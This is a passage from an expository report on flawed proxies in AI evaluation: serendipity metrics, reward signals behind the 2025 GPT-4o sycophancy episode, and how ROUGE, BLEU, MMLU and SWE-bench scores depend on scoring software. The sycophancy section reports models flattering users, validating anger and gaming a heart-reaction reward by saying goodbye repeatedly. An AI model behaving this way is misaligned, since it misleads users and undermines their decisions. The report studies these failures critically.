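Kang and colleagues tested serendipity formulas against people's judgments. They used Serendipity-2018 and a larger survey in which shoppers on the Chinese site Taobao rated whether a recommended product was a pleasant surprise. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Taobao Serendipity Dataset* page reports 13,741 responses, of which 11,446 remained after the researchers removed invalid ones, such as those that gave the same rating to two opposite questions. Kang and colleagues were left with 11,383 after further exclusions.

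Researchers tested four formulas, each from a paper that proposed a serendipitous recommender, and measured how well the scores correlated with users' answers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Method | Taobao | Serendipity-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| SNPR | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PURS | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| DESR | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SOG | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.11 | 0.11 |
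| GPT-4, five examples | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Best combination of language models | 0.20 | 0.22 |

SOG, the best formula, accounts for at most about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers, based on its squared correlation with them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formulas on Serendipity-2018, because users had liked every film, so a formula that gives most of its weight to relevance had little basis for telling the films apart. Kang and colleagues also converted each formula's output to a five-point scale, which loses detail. But the formulas did no better on the Taobao survey, which wasn't limited to liked items.

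The language models received the user's last ten items and the recommended one, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. The best results came from averaging three models' ratings and adding information about the user or the item. These combinations accounted for 4% to 5% of the variation, far more than the formulas did but still very little. Those percentages are probably slightly too high, since the researchers searched all combinations and reported the best ones.

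Tokutake and Okamoto's earlier test shows that a judge's accuracy can be misleading when serendipity is rare. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether each film in Serendipity-2018 was serendipitous for the user. The most accurate setup, with GPT-3.5, was right 84% of the time, but a program that always answered no would have been right 87% of the time. GPT-4 was right only 18% to 46% of the time, depending on the prompt, because it answered yes far too often. The prompts gave one example of each answer but did not define serendipity, so the results depended on how each model interpreted the word.

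In 2025, Tokutake and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a definition of serendipity and had it assess relevance, then unexpectedness, then serendipity. Its answers fell into the right category (negative, neutral or positive) 47% of the time, while always answering "negative" would have been right 62% of the time. Its average error was 0.85 points on a five-point scale. The researchers took this as a sign that it could distinguish serendipitous films from others, but their published counts imply that answering 2 every time would give an average error of only 0.63. A constant answer is useless for comparing recommenders, and GPT-4o-mini's answers may still contain some information that a constant lacks, but its average error doesn't show that they do.

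The researchers then used this judge to compare six recommenders on three datasets. The four designed for serendipity didn't consistently beat the two ordinary ones. This could mean that the designs don't work, or that the judge can't detect the serendipity they add.

All these models are much weaker than current ones, which may do better, but part of the problem is missing information, which a better model can't fully make up for. Ten film titles don't show whether a user has already heard of an eleventh. On Taobao, adding the results of a curiosity questionnaire raised one model's correlation from about 0.10 to 0.18, a larger gain than any from switching between the stronger models.

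### When a rough score is good enough

Researchers who use these formulas generally know that they are crude. They argue that surveys are expensive, that people's answers can change with time and mood, and that nobody could compare systems without some common score. De Lima and Peres propose making such a score more comparable by estimating the smallest and largest amounts of surprise that any list could offer a given user, then reporting where a system's list falls between them. A result of 20% would mean that the list falls a fifth of the way from the smallest amount to the largest. Because they define surprise as distance from known items, their scale makes those distances comparable but doesn't show that users feel surprised.

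Even a very noisy score that correlates weakly with individual answers can, like a click count, rank two systems correctly over many users if its errors affect both systems equally. This is most plausible for two versions of the same recommender, tested on the same data with the same baseline and rating threshold.

The defense is weakest for the comparison researchers most want to make, between an ordinary recommender and one designed for serendipity. Recommenders designed for serendipity often use the same proxies as the score. SOG, for example, reorders recommendations partly by how unpopular they are and how much they differ from the user's past. If the score also rewards unpopular and dissimilar items, SOG will do well whether or not its recommendations pleasantly surprise users. Tokutake and colleagues note that some studies even evaluate serendipity with a metric specific to one recommender,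 so the score isn't shared either.

Ratings can also understate usefulness. Kotkov and colleagues describe a study in which 21 people rated recommendations from a serendipitous system lower than those from an accurate one, yet most preferred to use the serendipitous system. A formula that treats high ratings as usefulness would have penalized the system most of them preferred.

Binst and Smets suggest validating each formula against the experience it might capture. Ge and colleagues' formula may predict whether users find something useful that they would have struggled to find alone, while a distance formula may predict whether they find something unusual and intriguing. Until someone runs those tests, a researcher can at least report the score under a literal name, such as "films rated four stars or more that are not among the 50 most popular".

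## User ratings as a training signal in GPT-4o

Recommender researchers use ratings to compare systems, but companies that make chat models also train the models on ratings, so a flaw in the ratings can change how the product behaves. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the chatbot was absurdly flattering. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

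Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should act, had a rule against this behavior. In the version of April 11, two weeks before the release, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback. In one example, a reply that only praises a supposed haiku breaks the rule because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllables.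 For GPT-4o, the construct is help, the Model Spec is the documented definition, and the implementation is the scoring system that OpenAI uses in training.

### How reward signals combine

OpenAI first trains a chat model on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Each score used in this stage is called a reward signal. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

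The simplest way to combine several signals is a weighted sum, as in X's ranking formula. OpenAI's account doesn't include its formula or weights, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta published theirs for a similar experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then added a third signal with a weight of up to 0.3, the predicted chance that a user would react to the answer with a heart.

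Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. An accurate answer explains the flaw, while a pleasing answer praises the plan and barely mentions it. With weights like Meta's, the scores might be:

| Signal | Weight | Accurate answer | Pleasing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total without ratings | | 0.93 | 0.79 |
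| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total with ratings | | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Adding the rating term reverses the choice. The weight on accuracy is unchanged, but its share of the total weight falls from 70% to 54%. Any rating weight above about 0.23 causes the reversal. With a weight of 0.1, the accurate answer would score higher, 0.96 to 0.88.

A signal's influence also depends on how much the answers differ on it. Safety doesn't affect this choice because both answers are equally safe. A plainly false answer with an accuracy of 0.2 would total only 0.71 and lose, however much users liked it. A rating term like this one could therefore make a model overpraise business plans without making it worse at arithmetic.

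OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say what the primary signal measured. Ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up records approval at the time of the answer, when the user often can't yet know whether the advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

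Besides the ratings, the update included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they might have contributed to sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion inside the company, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI removed only the ratings and retrained the model, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

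Meta did run such a test for heart reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tried each on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

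Hearts are rare, about one per 1,000 messages, so the 9.7% could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%. The goodbyes appeared because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, since goodbyes accompany satisfaction but don't produce it. Meta had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, but that correlation didn't prevent the problem.

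### The checks before release

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

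OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this version, known internally as HH, did best among several candidates and that its users were more likely to come back each day. But OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in such tests, so it was judging the model partly by the same kind of rating it had used in training. A model that had learned to please users would do well whether or not it helped them. Jacobs and Wallach warn about measures that share a weakness in this way.

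Finally, experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the *Times*, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

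A few people had reservations about the GPT-4o update, but its metrics were good. OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Facebook had faced a similar difficulty when it judged changes to its score for meaningful social interactions by their effect on that same score.

### The withdrawal and later changes

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't go back further because doing so would have lost improvements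 in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when the only evidence was expert judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and more informative release notes.

OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. This would help with advice that seems good at first but turns out badly. It might not help if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people returned, since HH had done well on that measure.

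In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users, still used GPT-4o every day.

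### Whether people rate flattery more highly

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to give better ratings to agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

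However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say in their 2025 preprint that they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the result could mean that people like flattery or just that they dislike condemnation.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no such instructions. A simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% correct, compared with 59.6% for the version without these instructions and 8.7% for the one told to agree. Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

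Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On average, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions' scores did not differ significantly from the ordinary version's. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the versions' tone as well as how much they agreed with users, so users may have objected to how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself.

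*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which extra flattery was slightly unpopular. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before some of the decisions, they talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in their initial leaning. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that people wanted more flattery than the ordinary chatbot gave them.

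Together, the experiments suggest that people rate an ordinary, fairly agreeable chatbot higher than one that challenges them, but that further flattery raises ratings little or not at all. This makes it harder to explain why users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred HH. They may have liked its other improvements, or they may welcome flattery more in personal conversations than in economic decisions.

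### What flattering answers do to people

After the live chats in Cheng and colleagues' study, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. The researchers also had participants write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read sycophantic replies, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and it reports a longer-term effect on how people experience conversations with each other.

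Flattery can also interfere with learning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. People who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

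Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. They compared people who used a chatbot with people who decided alone, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. With a more sycophantic chatbot, which raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, this benefit almost disappeared. Users apparently learned something from slanted advice, but they learned less when it was more slanted.

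### How current models score

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other leading models available in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024, despite the attention to sycophancy after the GPT-4o incident.

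Results can vary more among one company's models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored older Gemini models on requests for praise, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.77, its successor 2.5 Flash scored 3.66, and 3.0 Flash scored 2.64.

Instructions can reduce sycophancy without retraining. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time on questions about language research, where 50% would be neutral. The accuracy-first instructions lowered this to 55%. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 65% for the version with the instructions. The instructions also lowered users' ratings, so a company choosing between the two versions by ratings alone would keep the more sycophantic one.

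## Programs that compute ROUGE, BLEU and MMLU differently

Researchers who don't want to rely on users' ratings can compare a model's output with a text or answer key that people prepared in advance. The comparison takes little effort, flattery doesn't affect it, and anyone with the same data should get the same number. Three well-known scores of this kind are ROUGE for summaries, BLEU for translations and MMLU for general knowledge. Each has a published definition, but several programs compute it, as with the metrics in recommender libraries. Papers often report a score without naming the program that computed it.

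### ROUGE

In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin notes that judging the summaries in one large evaluation by hand would take more than 3,000 hours. Lin's faster method counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. Lin openly describes shared words as a proxy for quality.

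In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". Some programs first apply stemming, which reduces words to their stems so that "killed" matches "kill".

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "police kill the gunman" | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| "the gunman kill police" | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| "police kill the gunman", with stemming | 4/4 | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| "the gunman kill police", with stemming | 4/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |

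Stemming is a reasonable choice for the first summary, but it also gives a perfect ROUGE-1 to the second, which reverses the meaning.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured how such settings change the scores of news summaries made by a program that copies an article's first three sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100, stemming raised the program's ROUGE-1 score by 1.68 points, while the average difference between the five leading models on the same task was 0.50. Failing to mark where sentences end lowered the program's ROUGE-L score by 11.17 points.

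Grusky also reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores. Only 5% listed their settings, and 20% gave enough detail, in the paper or its code, for someone to repeat the calculation. About 35% cited a software package, and 76% of those cited one with scoring errors. To find the errors, Grusky ran 17 packages on about 13,000 summaries and compared their scores with those of ROUGE-1.5.5, Lin's original program. Only one package matched it throughout, and it comes with another package of the same name that did not match.

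One of the errors concerns how a program combines precision and recall. For ROUGE, precision (*P*) is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. The usual combination is

*F* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*),

with *β* set to 1 so that both count equally. A package from Microsoft, popular for scoring image captions, sets *β* to 1.2, which favors recall. According to Grusky, the package's revision history indicates that someone confused two settings of the original program and took the 1.2 from a different ROUGE score. Suppose one captioning system has a precision of 30% and a recall of 50%, and another has the reverse. With *β* at 1 they tie at 37.5, but with *β* at 1.2 the first system leads by 39.3 to 35.9. Nearly all captioning papers use this package, so their scores are still comparable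 with each other, but they favor systems that write longer captions.

The other, larger error is in a package called AJ/pyrouge, which wrongly prepares the text so that every character counts as a word. "Dog" and "god" then get a perfect ROUGE-1 score. When Grusky used this package to score the program that copies three sentences, its ROUGE-1 rose from 40.34 to 73.89, far above the 47.78 of the best real model in the comparison. The package runs ROUGE-1.5.5 internally, so a researcher could truthfully claim to have used the official program.

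Grusky counts a package as incorrect if any of its scores differ from the original program's, so the papers in the 76% didn't necessarily report wrong numbers. A popular package from Google computed ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correctly when stemming was off, and its errors were mainly in ROUGE-L. Grusky's estimate that more than 2,000 papers used a faulty package is uncertain because it assumes that papers citing no package used faulty ones at the same rate as papers that cited one.

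"Incorrect" here means that a score differs from a program's output, because the written definition doesn't determine a single score. Lin doesn't fix *β* for ROUGE-L, and reports that one series of evaluations used a value so high that only recall counted. Later researchers weighted precision and recall equally, and ROUGE-1.5.5 became the standard in practice.

Packages can also change after a paper comes out. The package files2rouge added stemming as an option in October 2019 and made it the default in August 2020. The 2020 BART paper apparently scored its model's summaries using a version without stemming. Anyone who scores those summaries with the newer default settings will therefore get different results, even though the package has the same name.

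### BLEU and what counts as a word

BLEU is based on precision, the share of a translation's words that also appear in a professional translation of the same text, called the reference. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", a translation consisting of "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7, because every word matches. *BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) therefore counts a word at most as many times as it appears in the reference, which reduces the precision to 2/7.

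A program computes this precision for single words (*p*₁) and for runs of two, three and four words (*p*₂ to *p*₄), and combines them:

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*BP* is a penalty for short translations. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter, where *r* is the reference's length in words and *c* is the translation's. Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

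The formula doesn't define what counts as a word. Suppose the reference is "She saved the rich-text file today." and a system's translation is "She saved the rich-text document today." A program has to decide whether the period belongs to "today" and whether "rich-text" is one word or two. This step is called tokenization.

| Tokenization | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
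| Split only at spaces | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 53.7 |
| Also separate the period | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 48.9 |
| Also split "rich-text" into two words | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59.5 |

The translation is the same in every row, but its score varies by more than ten points. The effect on a real test is much smaller, because BLEU pools the matches from thousands of sentences, most of which contain no hyphens.

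In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions, using three common ways of tokenizing the text. From German to English, the scores were 31.2, 31.7 and 33.0, a range of 1.8 points. The range averaged about one point across all 12 directions, which is more than many papers claim as an improvement. The official method of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, gave the highest score for German to English but the lowest for English to Czech, so readers can't convert one kind of score into another by adding a constant.

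Other choices had larger effects. Older translation systems often replaced rare words with a single "unknown" marker. If a researcher also does this to the reference, any unknown word matches any other. In Post's test, this raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post noticed the problem partly because an early version of his own workflow altered the reference and changed his scores by half a point.

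BLEU scores also depend on the number of reference translations. The same English–Finnish translations scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two, because a word could then match either one. Papineni and colleagues had warned about this in 2002. Test sets with the same name can also differ. WMT's 2014 English–German test circulated in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004.

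Papers often didn't include enough information to identify the method used. Post checked seven well-cited papers and couldn't identify it for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Post wrote a program called SacreBLEU to fix this. It downloads the reference translations, takes the system's output as ordinary text, and tokenizes both the way WMT does. Researchers never handle the references, so they can't accidentally alter them. Sharing a program had already worked in sentence parsing, where researchers had compared their scores for decades using one called evalb.

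SacreBLEU also prints a signature, a short line of text that records how it computed the score. It is a string of short codes with plus signs between them. Post's example begins "BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de", and its codes have these meanings:

| Part of the signature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | Capital and small letters count as different |
| l.en-de | English to German |
| #.1 | One reference |
| s.exp | Exponential smoothing, a way to handle runs of words with no matches |
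| t.wmt14 | The 2014 WMT test, in the shorter version |
| tok.13a | WMT's standard tokenization |
| v.1.2.10 | Version of SacreBLEU |

Two papers' scores are comparable if the papers print the same signature and the researchers gave the program ordinary text. The signature doesn't record any changes the researchers made to the translations beforehand. It also doesn't show whether BLEU is a good proxy for translation quality, a question Post deliberately set aside.

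### Three programs for MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, computer science and US history. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage a model answers correctly.

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, noticed that LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in the paper by its developers at Meta. The company that runs the leaderboard investigated, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs. All of them start from the same information. Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The programs turn these probabilities into answers in different ways:

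- The original program, from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The model is right if the correct letter is the most probable of the four.
- HELM, from Stanford, has the model write its answer. The model is right only if it writes the correct letter, so it gets no credit if it would rather write some other word.
- The Harness, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it. The model was right if the correct complete answer was the most probable.

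Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives a probability of 30% to the irrelevant word "Zygote", 25% to A, 20% to B and less to everything else. The original program marks the model right because A is more probable than the other three letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model writes "Zygote". The Harness compares the probabilities of complete answers. If the model gives the text of answer A a probability of 50% after the letter "A", and the text of answer B a probability of 70% after the letter "B", the complete answers have probabilities of 12.5% and 14%, so the model picks B and the Harness marks it wrong.

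Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The best of the eight models also depended on the program. It was LLaMA 65B under the original program and HELM, but Falcon 40B under the Harness. When Falcon 7B had to choose a letter, it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Its higher score on complete answers may mean that it knew some of the answers but couldn't connect them with the letters. The programs also worded the questions slightly differently, and Hugging Face didn't test the wording separately, so the way of choosing an answer may not explain the whole difference in scores.

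EleutherAI's contributors then changed the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face announced that it would recompute the leaderboard. They redefined the metric openly, and because Hugging Face reran the models, the new ranking didn't mix scores from the old and new versions of the Harness.

Developers' own announcements had the same problem. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a method in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and compared this with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 using the ordinary method. Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Gemini Ultra scored only 83.7% with the ordinary method. Using that method for both models would therefore have reversed the result.

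Mai and Liang retested 25 models on MMLU in 2024, using prompts that were as similar as possible. For 18 models, the new score was within two points of the published one. The other seven scored lower, by up to 5.0 points. The prompts couldn't be identical, partly because Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until they told it to answer with a single letter. Without that instruction, the test would have measured not only knowledge but also whether a model followed a format it hadn't been given.

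### Noise, faults and different tasks

More recent work shows that changing the program often makes little difference. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, looked at four libraries for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The libraries used different prompts and temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). When Epoch AI varied both for one of OpenAI's open models, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This range was not statistically significant, because with only 198 questions the standard error of a single score is about three points. Repeated runs of the same program varied about as much.

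Epoch AI also compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own results. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the comparison would have missed small ones, because a gap had to reach roughly four to six points to be significant. The published scores were higher for six models and averaged 0.7 points higher across all eight. Epoch AI chose only one model per developer, and the result may not apply to other benchmarks. GPQA is also an old test, and Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated".

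Other setups produce gaps far too large to be noise. In *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), Parupudi gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions, some of them from MMLU, in 26 setups that researchers might reasonably use. Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89%. It came first in 16 setups, and Qwen3 14B in eight. Labeling the options with digits instead of letters put Qwen3 ahead, whatever order the options were in. Two other models each came first once, by only one and three questions.

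The scoring method mattered most, as it may have in 2023. On average, models answered 60% of questions correctly in every order of the options, 40% in every prompt format, and 31% under every scoring method. When Parupudi compared probabilities instead of reading written answers, Mixtral 8x7B rose from 11th place to first or nearly first. Parupudi didn't separate wrong answers from ones the program couldn't read, so some of the variation may reflect models' formatting rather than their knowledge. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may be more consistent.

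Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found that such large effects are not typical. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, switching between scoring probabilities and scoring written answers changed a model's score by up to 40.9 points, but the median change was 2.8. They also found that one benchmark's program stopped each model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins its reasoning with a line break, so the program cut it off before it could answer. Fixing this and removing the reasoning before reading the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

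Companies that host a model can also introduce faults. Epoch AI found that some return empty or incomplete answers, particularly for new models. If an evaluator counts these as wrong, the score partly measures the company's reliability. An evaluator can fix faults like these and rerun the test.

Such a repair isn't possible when two programs set different tasks under one name. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one model through three popular packages with the same nominal settings. The model's scores varied by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's package compared the probabilities of complete answers, while Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared those of letters. Averaging the two scores would make little sense, since choosing a letter also requires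 a model to connect it with the right text. *SafetyRepro* therefore treats the gap as a sign that the packages aren't equivalent, rather than as measurement error.

A practical way to tell these situations apart is to rerun one program several times, then change one setting at a time and compare individual answers as well as total scores. If the scores stay within the range of the repeated runs, the change is probably harmless. If a setting moves every model's score by about the same amount, rankings within one setup are still usable, but scores from different setups aren't comparable. If the models' ranking changes more than chance would explain, reading the answers should show whether the program is misreading them or the models are doing a different task. Readers can rarely run these checks on published results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that 98% of 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a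 successor to MMLU, lack at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

The distinction is hardest to draw for AI agents, which work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Both numbers can be correct. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading products to find out how much AI can do.

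## SWE-bench and the use of tests to judge a software fix

People who evaluate software have an advantage over those who evaluate summaries and translations, because they can run the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this advantage in a benchmark built from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, or proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. *SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. A model receives the issue's text and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own change, or patch.

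SWE-bench is supposed to measure whether models can resolve real software issues. The score is the share of tasks for which the model's patch passes a set of hidden tests. Jimenez and colleagues disclosed this proxy from the start, writing that if all the tests pass, "we consider the proposed solution to have successfully resolved the issue". The code follows this definition. As with COMPAS, whose documentation openly defines recidivism by arrests, the problem arises when readers mistake the proxy for what it is meant to measure. Later descriptions encourage this mistake, such as Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the benchmark as testing whether models can implement "valid code fixes". Some of the tests are also faulty, so the result can be wrong even about whether a patch resolved its particular issue.

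### The hidden tests and the Verified subset

Each task has two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the original developer's fix and pass after it, so they check whether a patch solves the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch has broken anything else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets. Every task has at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test, and the median task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

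The FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from the pull request that resolved the issue. The developer wrote them to confirm one fix and had no reason to make sure they would accept every other correct fix or reject every wrong one.

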